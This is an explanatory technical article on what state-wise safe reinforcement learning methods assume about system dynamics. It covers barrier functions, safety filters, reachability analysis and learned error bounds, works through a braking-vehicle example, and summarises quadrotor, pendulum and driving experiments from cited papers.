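# What state-wise safe reinforcement learning methods assume about system dynamics

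## What is state-wise safety, and why does a guarantee need assumptions about the system?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to control a system by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the system's state (for example, a car's position and speed), picks an action and receives a number called the reward. The agent picks actions using a rule called its policy, which training adjusts to increase the total reward. After each action, the system moves to a new state, sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ), where sₜ is the current state and aₜ is the action. The function f is called the system's dynamics.

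An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns that an action is harmful by taking it. This is harmless in a video game, but a car or a robot arm can do damage in a single step. State-wise safe reinforcement learning therefore imposes a safety limit that must hold at every step, and searches for the policy that collects the most reward within that limit. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot holding a glass, which it may release only when the glass stands on a stable surface. A single early release ruins the task, however well the robot behaved before it.

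### Safe on average, or safe at every step

Most work on safe reinforcement learning starts from a looser requirement, the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical form of the set-up above, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost C, for instance 1 for each step on which the car is touching something and 0 otherwise, and demands that

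E[ Σₜ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ] ≤ d.

Here E is the average over all the runs that the policy may produce, γ is a discount factor just below 1 that makes later costs count for less, and d is a budget. The state-wise version keeps the cost function but drops both the sum and the average:

C(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ≤ w for every transition that the policy produces.

Suppose each collision costs 1, the budget d is 0.1, and discounting is negligible. A policy that hits the wall once in every ten runs meets the budget exactly, but it fails the state-wise test with w = 0. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) points out that even the optimal policy can satisfy the budget while individual runs break the limit, because the budget covers all starting states and runs together.

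There are intermediate versions, and some are less strict than they look. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven formulations. One bounds the expected cost separately at each time step, so an individual run can still exceed the limit. Another bounds the probability that a run ever enters an unsafe state. The strictest require the limit to hold at every step with probability 1. When noise disturbs the system or the agent has only a statistical model of it, researchers often require the limit to hold only with high probability, as in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026).

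In theory, setting the budget to zero in the older formulation gives state-wise safety. If costs are never negative and their total is zero, then every cost is zero, as Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) observe in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. In practice, according to Zhao and colleagues, the standard algorithms for the average-cost problem fail to reach zero violations even with the threshold set to zero. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, suggest that one reason is that the learner receives less and less information about what causes violations as they become rare.

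In experiments by Hao and colleagues on PointGoal, a simulated navigation task, a widely used average-cost algorithm called constrained policy optimization still broke the limit in about 50% of episodes at the end of training. Their new method broke it in 4.9% of episodes, and in only 0.3% on a related task with a four-legged robot. The improvement is large, but these are measured failure rates, and a guarantee would have to rule out even the remaining 0.3%.

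### During training, or only afterwards

Training produces a long sequence of policies, each slightly different from the one before. Safety after convergence requires only the final policy to stay within the limit, while safety during training requires every policy in the sequence to do so, including the first, whose parameters are usually random.

A task in which a car has to brake before an obstacle shows the difference. Yang and colleagues tested the policy from many starting states at several points in training. After 10 iterations, it still crashed from high speeds. After 10,000, it stopped in time from nearly every state in which stopping was physically possible. The early crashes may not matter to someone who trains in a simulator and deploys only the last policy, but they are the main concern for someone who trains on a real car.

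The weaker requirement lets an agent visit unsafe states during training, so it explores more widely, which can help its reward. The designer also needs to know less about the system beforehand. But methods of this kind usually give up the formal guarantee. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, presents a method that learns which actions are survivable without direct access to the dynamics. It cuts the failures that accumulate during training by at least two orders of magnitude compared with established baselines, but this does not prove that none will occur.

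### A safe state can already be lost

A system can be within its limit and have no way of staying there, so checking the limit at each step is not enough. For example, a vehicle may be approaching a wall at speed v from a distance d (here d is a distance, not a cost budget), with brakes that slow it by at most b metres per second every second. The vehicle must not hit the wall, so the limit is d ≥ 0.

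Full braking stops the vehicle after v/b seconds. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it travels v²/(2b). The vehicle is recoverable only if

v²/(2b) ≤ d.

At 10 m/s with b = 5 m/s², the vehicle needs 10 m to stop. At 20 m/s it needs 40 m, since the distance grows with the square of the speed. If the vehicle is 8 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, it has not hit anything yet, so a monitor that checks only the current state would report no problem. But even if it brakes as hard as it can from that instant, it hits the wall 1.1 seconds later at about 4.5 m/s, and no policy can do better.

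This small problem is a standard test in the field. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) uses it with starting states drawn only from the region v² ≤ 2bd, the same inequality rearranged, which excludes starts where a crash is unavoidable. Yang and colleagues use it to test a controller that plans a few steps ahead and checks d ≥ 0 at each planned step. With a short planning horizon, the controller crashed from some states in which the vehicle could still have stopped, because the wall lay beyond the horizon until it was too late to brake. With a horizon of ten steps of 0.1 seconds, the problem almost disappeared. The horizon needed depends on the speed and the brakes, that is, on the dynamics.

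### From a recoverable state to a proof

The states that satisfy the limit, here all those with d ≥ 0, form the safe set. Hao and colleagues use the term this way, but Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, call these states the constraint set and reserve "safe set" for a smaller subset in which the system can remain forever. In the example, this smaller set excludes the vehicle at 8 m and 10 m/s.

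A proof must establish forward invariance, meaning that a system that starts in a given set and follows a given policy never leaves that set. The set of recoverable states is forward invariant under a policy that brakes fully whenever the margin runs out. The set d ≥ 0 is not forward invariant under any policy, because a fast vehicle close to the wall will leave the set whatever the driver does.

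To show this, define a number that measures the margin,

φ = v²/(2b) − d.

Such a function is a safety index. φ is at most 0 in states that count as safe and recoverable, and positive in all others. If the vehicle brakes at a rate a between 0 and b, its speed falls by a per second and its distance shrinks by v per second, so φ changes at the rate v(1 − a/b). φ rises at rate v when the vehicle coasts (a = 0) and stays constant when it brakes fully (a = b). A vehicle on the boundary, where φ = 0, can therefore keep φ at 0 by braking fully until it stops.

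That argument considered only the boundary, which a theorem by Nagumo shows is sufficient. As Wang and colleagues state it, some policy can keep the system in a closed set forever if and only if, at every point of the boundary, there is an action that does not push the state outwards. This reduces a question about infinitely many futures to a separate check at each boundary state, but each check depends on f. The proof for the vehicle used the facts that distance shrinks at the rate v, that braking reduces speed at the rate a, and that b is 5, and it needs all three.

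The theorem also shows how a plausible index can fail. Suppose a designer uses φ = v²/(4b) − d, which implies that 5 m is enough to stop from 10 m/s. Even under full braking, this φ rises at a rate of v/2, so no available action keeps it from rising at its boundary. The index lacks feasibility, the property that every state the system can reach has at least one safe action. Yang and colleagues found a similar problem in their braking task. With one choice of parameters that broke the index's design rule, the controller stayed safe from a smaller region of states than the index had marked as admissible.

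With a valid index in hand, a designer can leave the learning agent alone and put a safety filter between it and the system. (Other papers say shield, safety layer or safeguard.) Wang and colleagues break a filter down into a monitor that judges the proposed action, a fallback policy that is known to be safe, and a rule for stepping in. A common form of that rule, which Zhao and colleagues describe, takes the agent's proposal and finds the closest action a for which

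φ(f(s, a)) ≤ 0.

Let the vehicle travel at 10 m/s, let the filter act every 0.1 seconds, and let the agent always propose to coast:

- At 12 m the filter lets the proposal pass, because the vehicle will still have 11 m left and needs 10.
- At 10.5 m coasting would leave 9.5 m. The filter replaces it with gentle braking at about 2.5 m/s², just enough to put the next state on the boundary.
- At 10 m the only admissible action is full braking.

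Much of the literature expresses the same idea with the sign reversed, using a control barrier function h = −φ that must stay at or above 0. The usual barrier condition also limits how fast h may fall as it nears zero. As a result, in experiments by Yang and colleagues, the car began to slow down well before the boundary under the barrier condition, but only once it reached the boundary under the safety index. The meaning of h also varies between papers. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses h for the limit itself, with h(x) ≤ 0 meaning safe.

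A filter needs more than a correct formula to work. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, it also needs up-to-date estimates of the current state with justified error bounds, corrective actions that are available to the system, and a fallback for when the optimization finds no solution. The vehicle's filter, for example, is reliable only if its measurement of d is accurate.

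### Why data alone cannot prove safety

The filter has to evaluate f. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) write that starting with no knowledge of f and learning it safely from experience is "impossible without further assumptions". They point out that in a discontinuous system, even a slight change in the policy can lead to drastically different behaviour. For example, a car's brakes might grip with the pedal at 50% but release at 51%.

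More data does not remove the difficulty, because any finite record of a car's behaviour is compatible with infinitely many functions f, including some in which the next untried pedal position releases the brakes. The agent also cannot check this safely, because checking means trying the action. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that an agent must draw conclusions about states it has never visited, some of which may be dangerous, to enlarge the region it considers safe. Those conclusions require an assumption about f that connects visited states to unvisited ones.

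They assume Lipschitz continuity, a common assumption in control theory. A function is Lipschitz continuous if there is a number L, its Lipschitz constant, such that moving the input by some distance moves the output by at most L times that distance. Suppose a robot turns at 30 degrees per second when the steering command is 1.0, and L is 20 degrees per second per unit of command. At an untested command of 1.1, the robot must turn at between 28 and 32 degrees per second. One measurement therefore limits the possible turning rates at other commands, and the limits widen with distance from the measured command. No such L exists for the brakes that release with a sudden jump between 50% and 51%.

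A second tool, the Gaussian process, is a statistical model that returns a prediction and an uncertainty for each input. The uncertainty is small near recorded data and grows away from it. Suppose a Gaussian process is fitted to braking records, with many from dry roads and very few from gravel. It might predict a deceleration of 5.0 m/s² give or take 0.2 on dry roads, and 5.0 give or take 1.5 on gravel. A cautious controller plans for the weakest braking within the error bar. At 10 m/s it would keep 10.4 m from the wall on the dry road and 14.3 m on the gravel.

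This is safe only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its error bars contain the true dynamics with the stated probability. Berkenkamp and colleagues need a stronger version of this, in which the error stays within the bars for all states and all actions at once with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number that the user picks. The bars must hold everywhere at once because even a low failure rate adds up over a long run. Error bars that each fail one time in twenty would be acceptable in most of statistics, but over a thousand steps such a model could be wrong dozens of times, and one of those errors may be enough to make the system unsafe.

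### Access, regularity and fidelity

Papers in this field state their assumptions in short phrases such as "white-box dynamics", "Lipschitz dynamics" or "with a digital twin". These are different kinds of assumption, but surveys tend to list them side by side, which makes them look like points on a scale from strong to weak.

| Phrase | Access: what can the method consult? | Regularity: how abruptly may the system respond? | Fidelity: how close is the model to the real system? |
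|---|---|---|---|
| White-box dynamics | The written equations | Left open | Often taken as exact |
| Digital twin | The next state for any chosen state and action | Left open | Built to match one particular system |
| Lipschitz continuity | Left open | Change at a bounded rate | Left open |
| Calibrated Gaussian process | Recorded transitions | Smoothness, through the choice of model | Error bounded, with a stated probability |

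Access concerns the form in which the method gets its information. Equations allow the kind of calculus used above for φ. A black-box simulator, which can only be queried, lets the filter test an action without showing why it works. Recorded samples cover only the places where the system has been. Wang and colleagues group black-box simulators with direct interaction with the system, which is reasonable for choosing an algorithm. But the two differ greatly for safety during training, because one can start a simulator at full speed a metre from the wall without damaging anything.

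Knowing more about a system's dynamics does not always make a controller safer. Wang and colleagues compared several methods on a model car that had to stay on a race track. Two of them used barrier functions derived by hand from the full equations. One accounted only for the track boundary and kept the car safe in 68% of runs. The other combined several constraints, which together may not form a valid barrier function, and kept the car safe in 86%. A filter learned purely from black-box transitions, with the car's position expressed relative to the track, had no collisions. The learned filter came without a proof that it would never collide, but the result shows that having the equations does not guarantee a feasible index.

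Regularity is a property of the system, whatever form our information about it takes. A walking robot can have discontinuous dynamics even when an engineer knows all its equations, because its foot meets the ground abruptly. Other systems may respond gradually even though nobody can write down their equations. White-box methods therefore still need to address regularity. Wang and colleagues, for example, assume that their known f is Lipschitz continuous in the state, a standard condition for ensuring that a starting state and a sequence of controls determine a single trajectory.

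Fidelity is how closely a model matches the system it represents. El Mabsout (2022), in *Survey on safe robot control via learning*, notes that verifying a controller requires a model accurate enough for the guarantee to carry over, and describes the sim-to-real gap as the difference in dynamics between a simulation and reality. A model may be exact, have an error of known maximum size, or have an error that nobody has bounded. The braking example contains a discrepancy of this kind. Yang and colleagues simulate their car in steps of 0.1 seconds, and during each step the car moves at the speed it had when the step began. A simulated car that brakes from 10 m/s at 5 m/s² therefore travels 10.5 m before it stops, while the formula v²/(2b) gives 10 m. The two models differ by half a metre, although both are white-box and smooth. An engineer who knows that the difference is at most half a metre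 can add that much to the required distance and keep the proof, but without a known limit the engineer cannot tell how much to add.

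## What does a method assume when it needs the equations of motion?

The filter for the braking vehicle relies on known equations of motion. Many methods for state-wise safety also take such equations as given and use calculus to work out which actions are safe. The resulting filter needs little computation to run, but its guarantee depends on every number in the equations.

### From equations to a small optimization problem

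Control engineers write the state as x and the action as u, and they usually work in continuous time, where ẋ is the rate at which the state changes. Most barrier-function methods assume that the equations have the control-affine form

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u.

In this notation f is only the drift, the motion that occurs when the action is zero, and g is the effect of each unit of action. Both f and g may depend on the state in complicated ways, but the action may not appear squared or inside a sine. The braking vehicle fits this form, with state (d, v), braking rate u as the action, and equations ḋ = −v and v̇ = −u.

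Its barrier function is h = d − v²/(2b), which is the safety index with the sign reversed. As the vehicle moves, h changes at the rate

ḣ = −v + (v/b)u.

For any control-affine system, the chain rule gives ḣ = ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u, where ∇h contains the slope of h with respect to each state variable. Once the filter has measured the state, everything except u is known, so ḣ is a linear function of the action.

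The filter must stop h from falling below 0. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, require that

ḣ ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. On the boundary, h may not fall at all, which is Nagumo's condition. Further inside, h may fall, but more slowly as the margin shrinks. Earlier papers often demanded ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere, which would forbid the vehicle from ever using up any of its margin. A controller that applies the condition only at the boundary has a different problem: its commands jump there, and it may chatter, flipping rapidly between two commands.

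The simplest choice is α(h) = ch, with c a constant. For the vehicle, the condition then becomes

u ≥ b(1 − ch/v).

With b = 5 m/s² and c = 1 per second, a vehicle moving at 10 m/s may coast when it is 20 m from the wall. At the same speed, it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more when it is 15 m away, and fully when it is 10 m away. With c = 5 per second, it could coast until it was 12 m away.

The filter chooses the action u that minimizes ‖u − u_agent‖², the squared distance from the agent's proposal, subject to this inequality and the actuator limits. Because the objective is quadratic and the constraints are linear, this is a quadratic program, and standard software solves a small one within a single control step. The vehicle has only one action, so it needs no solver. The filter applies the agent's braking rate or the bound above, whichever is larger. With several actions, such as braking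 and steering, the inequality permits only the points on one side of a flat surface, and the program finds the permitted point nearest the agent's proposal. If u entered the equations through a sine, the permitted region might be curved or in several pieces, and the nearest point could be hard to find.

Ames and colleagues applied the method to simulated cruise control and lane keeping. They expressed both safety and the performance goal, such as holding a set speed, as constraints in a single optimization problem, and allowed the solver to relax only the performance constraint.

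The designer therefore has to supply f, g, the actuator limits and a function h for which the program has a solution in every state with h ≥ 0. Finding h is usually the hardest part. If the designer uses the limit itself, h = d, then ḣ = −v, which does not contain u, so the inequality does not constrain the brakes. Higher-order barrier functions address this by also restricting how fast ḣ changes.

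Actuator limits cause a separate problem, because the inequality may require more braking than the brakes can deliver. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives calculations for linear systems that certify a region of states where the program always has a solution. It also identifies conflicts that no choice of constants like c can remove. One example is the double integrator, a system whose action sets its acceleration, as in the braking vehicle. Results of this kind determine whether the program is feasible for the equations as written, but they don't test whether those equations are correct.

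### When one number is wrong

Suppose the brake pads have worn, so the vehicle can brake at no more than 4 m/s², but the filter still uses b = 5. If the filter steps in only at the boundary, the agent coasts at 10 m/s until it is 10 m from the wall, and the filter then commands full braking. According to the proof, h will now stay at 0. But the vehicle needs 100/(2 × 4) = 12.5 m to stop, so it hits the wall at √(100 − 2 × 4 × 10) ≈ 4.5 m/s, even though the filter issued the command required by the proof at every step.

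The error shows up in the measurements. Under the weaker brakes, h falls at a rate of v/5, which is 2 m/s at first. After a tenth of a second, h is about −0.2 m, which the proof rules out. The quadratic program no longer has a solution, since it would need more than 5 m/s² of braking. But the vehicle is already braking as hard as it can, and it could no longer stop in time once it passed the 12.5 m mark, before the filter intervened.

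A more cautious filter can hide the same error. With c = 1 per second and an agent that always proposes to coast, the filter starts braking 20 m from the wall when the vehicle approaches at 10 m/s. The braking rate peaks at about 3.7 m/s², which the worn brakes can deliver, so the vehicle doesn't hit the wall. At 20 m/s the filter starts braking at 60 m. By the time the required rate reaches the worn brakes' limit of 4 m/s², the vehicle is still moving at about 15 m/s and needs 28 m to stop, but only 26 m remain. It hits the wall at between 4 and 5 m/s. A team that tested only at 10 m/s would see no collisions and have no reason to doubt the value of b.

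The standard solution is a robust barrier condition. The engineer adds an unknown disturbance w to the equation, giving v̇ = −u + w, assumes that |w| never exceeds some bound W, and requires the inequality to hold for every w within that bound. For the worn brakes, W = 1 m/s² is enough.

Adding this margin to the old inequality does not work by itself. On the old boundary, the worst-case condition requires u ≥ b + W, or 6 m/s², which is more than even new brakes can provide. The engineer also has to redraw the safe set by replacing b with b − W:

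h = d − v²/(2(b − W)).

Full braking then satisfies the worst-case condition everywhere in the set, but the vehicle must keep farther from the wall as W increases. At 10 m/s, it must keep 12.5 m away for W = 1, 16.7 m for W = 2, 25 m for W = 3 and 50 m for W = 4. For W = 5, no distance is enough. In a hall 20 m long, a filter with W = 3 would never let the vehicle reach 10 m/s, even if its brakes were in perfect condition.

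Recent work makes such filters easier to tune, but still needs the equations of motion. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) starts from a convex set in which the controller can keep the system. It defines the barrier function by how much that set must be scaled for its boundary to pass through the current state. One parameter sets how early the filter intervenes. Under a bounded disturbance, the filter keeps the system within its constraints and brings it back towards the set if it leaves. The paper also offers a faster learned approximation, but the guarantee covers only the exact version.

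### Computing the safe set against a worst-case opponent

One line of algebra was enough to redraw the vehicle's safe set, but for most systems nobody can guess a valid h. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability can compute one by treating safety as a game between the controller and an imaginary opponent who chooses the disturbance within its bound.

Let l(x) be the distance from the state x to the nearest violation of the limit, negative if x already violates it. V(x) is the lowest value that l ever reaches starting from x when the controller keeps l as high as it can and the disturbance pushes it as low as it can. The states where V(x) ≥ 0 form the largest set from which the controller can stay within the limit forever against any disturbance within the bound.

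For the braking vehicle, l is the distance d. The controller's best move is to brake fully and the opponent's is to weaken the brakes by W throughout, so V = d − v²/(2(b − W)), the same function as before. For other systems, a computer works backwards in time over a grid of states. It starts with V = l and solves

min{ l(x) − V, ∂V/∂t + max_u min_w ∇V·f(x, u, w) } = 0

until V stops changing. Here f is the full equation of motion, including the disturbance. The first term stops V from exceeding l, since the worst moment of a run cannot be better than the present one. The second contains the best rate of change that the controller can secure against the worst disturbance.

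The grid is the method's main practical limit. With 100 points per state variable, a system with two variables needs 10,000 grid points, and one with six needs a trillion. Engineers can sometimes split a large system into smaller, loosely connected parts, but the basic calculation suits systems with few variables.

Someone also has to choose W, the bound on model error used in the calculation. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) explain in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* that a wide bound may leave a small or even empty safe set, while a narrow one may fail to cover the real error, which voids the guarantee. Their framework starts with nominal equations and a cautious bound, then learns the bound from data.

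While V is positive, any learning algorithm may control the system. When V reaches 0, a safe policy takes over and applies the action that raises V fastest under the worst disturbance. Fisac and colleagues prefer this action to the smallest possible correction because it gains the most margin in case the model is slightly wrong. The computer records the gap between the measured acceleration and the acceleration the nominal equation gives, and fits a Gaussian process to these gaps. It then takes the 95% interval at each state as the new disturbance bound and recomputes V. If the Gaussian process is calibrated, the bound tightens where the data justify it.

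Recomputing V can take seconds or minutes, and the old bound may fail in the meantime. The framework therefore also checks the bound during operation, using new measurements to update the probability that the true disturbance at the current state lies within it. If this probability falls below a threshold, the safe policy takes over even when V is well above 0.

Retreating can help because the bound does not have to be right everywhere. By a theorem in the paper, if the bound is right at every point of a single surface V = m, with m at least 0, the safe policy can keep a system that starts with V ≥ m from ever crossing that surface. A drone whose model is wrong only near the floor can still be safe higher up. But verifying this condition requires checking the whole surface, and the numerical methods that Fisac and colleagues cite can handle only about 25 points. In their flights they used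 a check at the current state, which takes less computation but gives only a local guarantee.

### The quadrotor flights

Fisac and colleagues tested the framework on real quadrotors, small helicopters with four rotors, which had to learn to follow a changing target height without touching the floor or a ceiling at 2.8 m. The model of vertical motion was

acceleration = k_T u − 9.8 + k₀ + w(x),

where u is the thrust command between 0 and 1, and w covers everything that the model leaves out. The team measured the constants k_T and k₀ by running the rotors with the vehicle on a scale. Motion-capture cameras supplied the position, and a separate on-board controller handled sideways movement.

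In the first flight, the learning controller started in mid-air with all its weights at zero, so the quadrotor fell freely. The safe policy, computed for disturbances of up to ±1.5 m/s², commanded maximum thrust and stopped the fall just above the floor. For a while the quadrotor chattered at the edge of the safe set, which slowed learning because the algorithm rarely received data on the results of its own commands. The quadrotor climbed after about 40 seconds, was roughly following the target by 60 seconds, and never crashed.

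The second flight tested the learned bound on disturbances. The first Gaussian process, fitted to ten seconds of data, gave a bound that was too narrow and a safe set that was too large. The flight stayed safe because the framework did not rely on the learned model alone. When the quadrotor measured disturbances close to the edge of the bound, the online check repeatedly handed control to the safe policy, which kept the vehicle away from the ground. A new fit to 20 seconds of data produced a smaller safe set, and the interventions for lack of confidence stopped.

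In the third flight, a lighter quadrotor started with a bound of ±2 m/s², which easily covered the model's error in still air. After about 45 seconds, the team switched on a fan near the floor. Without the online check, the quadrotor struck the ground repeatedly, even though it still had its safe policy. With the check, it detected the mismatch and avoided the region for the rest of the flight. This is good evidence that a proof can fail on hardware when its bound is wrong, and that monitoring can help. The evidence that monitoring is enough is weaker, because the fan's effect grew gradually as the quadrotor descended, which left room to retreat. The worn brakes can't be detected early in this way, because their weakness shows only when the vehicle needs full braking.

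### Adding a learned correction to the quadratic program

The same combination of known equations and a learned error also fits into a quadratic program. RL-CBF, a method that Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019) introduced in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, works in discrete time and splits the dynamics into

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ) + g(sₜ)aₜ + w(sₜ).

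The designer supplies f and g, which may be crude, for instance a robot model that ignores friction. A Gaussian process learns the remainder w from recorded transitions and returns a mean μ(s) and a standard deviation σ(s). The barrier functions are linear, h(s) = pᵀs + q, where p is a list of weights and q a constant. The filter then makes the smallest correction to the agent's action for which

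pᵀ[f(s) + g(s)a + μ(s)] − k_δ|p|ᵀσ(s) + q ≥ (1 − η)h(s) − ε.

The left side is a pessimistic forecast of h at the next step, equal to the predicted value minus k_δ standard deviations, where k_δ = 2 gives roughly 95% confidence. The right side is the minimum allowed value, a fraction 1 − η of the present margin. The action still enters linearly, so the problem remains a quadratic program. The constraint is in effect a robust barrier condition with a learned bound that shrinks as data accumulate.

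The slack variable ε ensures that the program has a solution even when no action is safe. Its penalty weight is around 10¹², so the solver uses it only when necessary. If ε is 0 for every state in the safe set, the set is forward invariant with probability 1 − δ. If some states need a positive ε, the theorem at best covers a larger set, whose boundary lies at h = −ε/η for the largest ε needed, and the added part violates the original limit. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a valid h and that finding one is difficult. Zhao and colleagues add that the guarantee depends on the control-affine form and a well-calibrated Gaussian process, which makes the method hard to apply to high-dimensional systems.

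Cheng and colleagues tested RL-CBF in two simulations. In the first, a motor had to balance a pendulum within 1 radian of upright. The pendulum's true mass and length were both 1, but the filter's model set both to 1.4. The pendulum still stayed within the limit throughout training, while two standard learning algorithms without the filter broke the limit badly. By the end of training, the filter no longer had to intervene because the method also feeds past corrections back into the policy.

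The 40% error was in the direction that made the pendulum easier to keep safe. In the pendulum's equations, the effect of torque is proportional to 1/(ml²), so the real motor was about 2.7 times as effective as the filter's model implied. Holding the pendulum still at the edge of the safe region took about half the torque that the model predicted. The worn brakes are the opposite case, because they are weaker than their model implies. The pendulum's error also multiplies the action, whereas the learned term w(s) depends only on the state, so the theorem does not strictly cover the experiment.

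The second simulation had five cars in a line, and the learning agent drove the fourth. The filter kept the required gaps of at least 2 m in every run, even though its model left out the car's drag and described the neighbouring drivers inaccurately. Without the filter, almost all runs had collisions, even late in training. Here too, the error helps keep the gap to the car in front, since drag makes the real car slow down faster than the model predicts.

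### Proofs about a simplified vehicle

Some methods make the proof manageable by using equations that are simpler than the vehicle. ShieldNN, by Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues (2020), steers a car around a fixed obstacle using the kinematic bicycle model, which merges each pair of wheels into one:

ṙ = v cos(ξ − β)
ξ̇ = −(v/r) sin(ξ − β) − (v/ℓ) sin β
v̇ = a

Here r is the distance to the obstacle, ξ the car's orientation relative to it, v the speed, a the acceleration, ℓ a length of the car, and β an angle that depends on the steering. The equations contain no forces, so they don't account for tyre grip, and they allow the steering angle to change instantly.

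Because β appears inside sines, the model is not control-affine, and the usual quadratic program does not apply. Ferlez and colleagues observed that the safe steering angles for each orientation seem to form a single interval. They wrote an algorithm that verifies this for a given car, then built a small neural network that moves any unsafe steering command into the interval. Their barrier function leaves out speed, so the filter corrects the steering but never brakes. In the tests, the filter had to keep the car at least 4 m from an obstacle behind it and 7.7 m from one straight ahead.

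The tests used CARLA, a driving simulator with a more detailed car. Each row shows the share of 200 test episodes in which the car hit an obstacle.

| How the agent trained | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacles, no filter | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Obstacles, no filter | 8.5% | 0% |
| Obstacles and filter | 44% | 0% |

Without the filter, the agent that had trained with it did much worse than the agent that had trained on obstacles alone, presumably because it had never needed to avoid obstacles itself. The agent trained with the filter also had three collisions during training, although the proof rules out all collisions. Ferlez and colleagues believe, but did not test, that these came from the difference between the bicycle model and CARLA's car. The filter also made the car hit the kerb more often, an effect the theorem does not cover. At the end of training, this happened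 in 30% of episodes with the filter and 8% without it, because the barrier function did not include the edge of the road.

ShieldNN has no margin for the difference between its model and the car. *Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard (RTS)* (2020) adds one. Its agent chooses a short planned trajectory, and the method checks every position that the vehicle could occupy along it. For a simulated drone, as *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (2022) writes out, the planned velocity along each axis is

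v + at − (2a + 3(v − u))t² + (a + 2(v − u))t³,

where v and a are the velocity and acceleration at the start, and u is the velocity that the agent has chosen. The drone reaches u at t = 1 with zero acceleration, and then slows to a standstill, so that the whole plan lasts 3 seconds. Since every checked plan ends at rest, the drone can finish its current plan if it finds no safe new one.

The drone's full equations are nonlinear, and the drone cannot follow such a curve exactly. RTS therefore widens each plan by a tracking error, which it estimates by sampling from the full equations. Its theorem holds only if the true error stays within that estimate. The margin covers the gap between the simple plan and the full equations, but RTS assumes that the full equations are accurate. Sampling from them cannot detect a change in the real vehicle, such as worn brakes.

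## What does a method assume when it can only query a simulator?

Engineers often have a simulator of a robot but no equations that a quadratic program could use, because the physics engine computes friction, contact and joint motion in code that a safety filter can only query. *Model-free Safe Control for Zero-Violation Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and Liu, 2021) builds a safety filter from such queries alone. Its implicit safe set algorithm (ISSA) fixes a safety index before training, then at each step tries actions in the simulator until it finds a safe one. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2024) extends the safety proof to controllers that act at intervals rather than continuously.

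### An index built from speed and braking limits

ISSA addresses one problem, a robot on flat ground that must not collide with obstacles. It treats the robot and the obstacles as circles. Let d be the distance between the robot's centre and an obstacle's centre, d_min the smallest distance allowed, and ḋ the rate at which d changes, which is negative when the robot approaches. The index for that obstacle is

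φ = σ + d_minⁿ − dⁿ − kḋ,

and the robot's overall index is the largest value over all obstacles. The designer picks the safety margin σ, the exponent n and the weight k on the approach speed, all positive.

The index needs the speed term for the same reason that h = d failed for the braking vehicle. Zhao and colleagues illustrated this by picking an unsafe state at random and testing actions across the robot's whole range. None of them lowered an index based only on distance, but some lowered the index that included speed, and the range of safe actions grew with k.

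The design rule says how large k must be:

n(σ + d_minⁿ + k·v_max)^((n−1)/n) / k ≤ |a_min| / v_max.

Here v_max is the highest speed of the robot relative to an obstacle, and |a_min| is its strongest braking. When n = 1 the exponent is zero, the bracket becomes 1, and the rule reduces to

k ≥ v_max / |a_min|.

A robot with a top relative speed of 1 m/s and braking of 2 m/s² therefore needs k ≥ 0.5 seconds.

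This case is easy to check by hand. If the robot heads straight for an obstacle at speed v and brakes at rate b, φ changes at the rate v − kb. Braking keeps φ from rising if k ≥ v/b, so top speed requires the largest k. Other headings are easier because turning also helps.

So the designer needs two numbers instead of the equations of motion, but the robot must stay farther from obstacles than stopping requires. With n = 1, a robot driving straight at an obstacle counts as safe only if its distance from the obstacle exceeds d_min by at least σ + kv. Ignoring the margin σ, that is 0.5 m at 1 m/s, where the robot can stop in 0.25 m, and 0.25 m at 0.5 m/s, where it can stop in 0.06 m. With n = 2, d_min = 0.15 m and a negligible margin, the rule gives k ≥ 1.02, and the robot must keep about 0.87 m beyond d_min at top speed. Zhao and colleagues also found that the return fell as k rose on a task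 with four hazards, so they recommend the smallest k that leaves a safe action in every state.

### Searching for the nearest safe action

During operation, the filter picks the nearest safe action u, as in the braking example, but its condition also covers unsafe starts:

φ(f(x, u)) ≤ max{φ(x) − η, 0}.

If the robot starts with a positive φ, the index must fall by at least η per step until it reaches 0.

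In a black-box system the safe actions may form a region of any shape, so a quadratic program cannot find the nearest one. ISSA instead finds the edge of this region with a search procedure called AdamBA (adaptive momentum boundary approximation). If the simulator shows that the proposal is unsafe, the search runs as follows:

1. Starting from the proposal, AdamBA picks several random directions in the space of actions.
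2. Along each direction it tries actions further and further out, doubling its step each time, until the simulator returns a next state with an acceptable φ. It drops any direction that leaves the actuators' range.
3. It then repeatedly halves the interval between the last unsafe action and the first safe one, until the interval is shorter than a chosen tolerance, and keeps the safe end.
4. The filter applies whichever of these safe actions is closest to the proposal.

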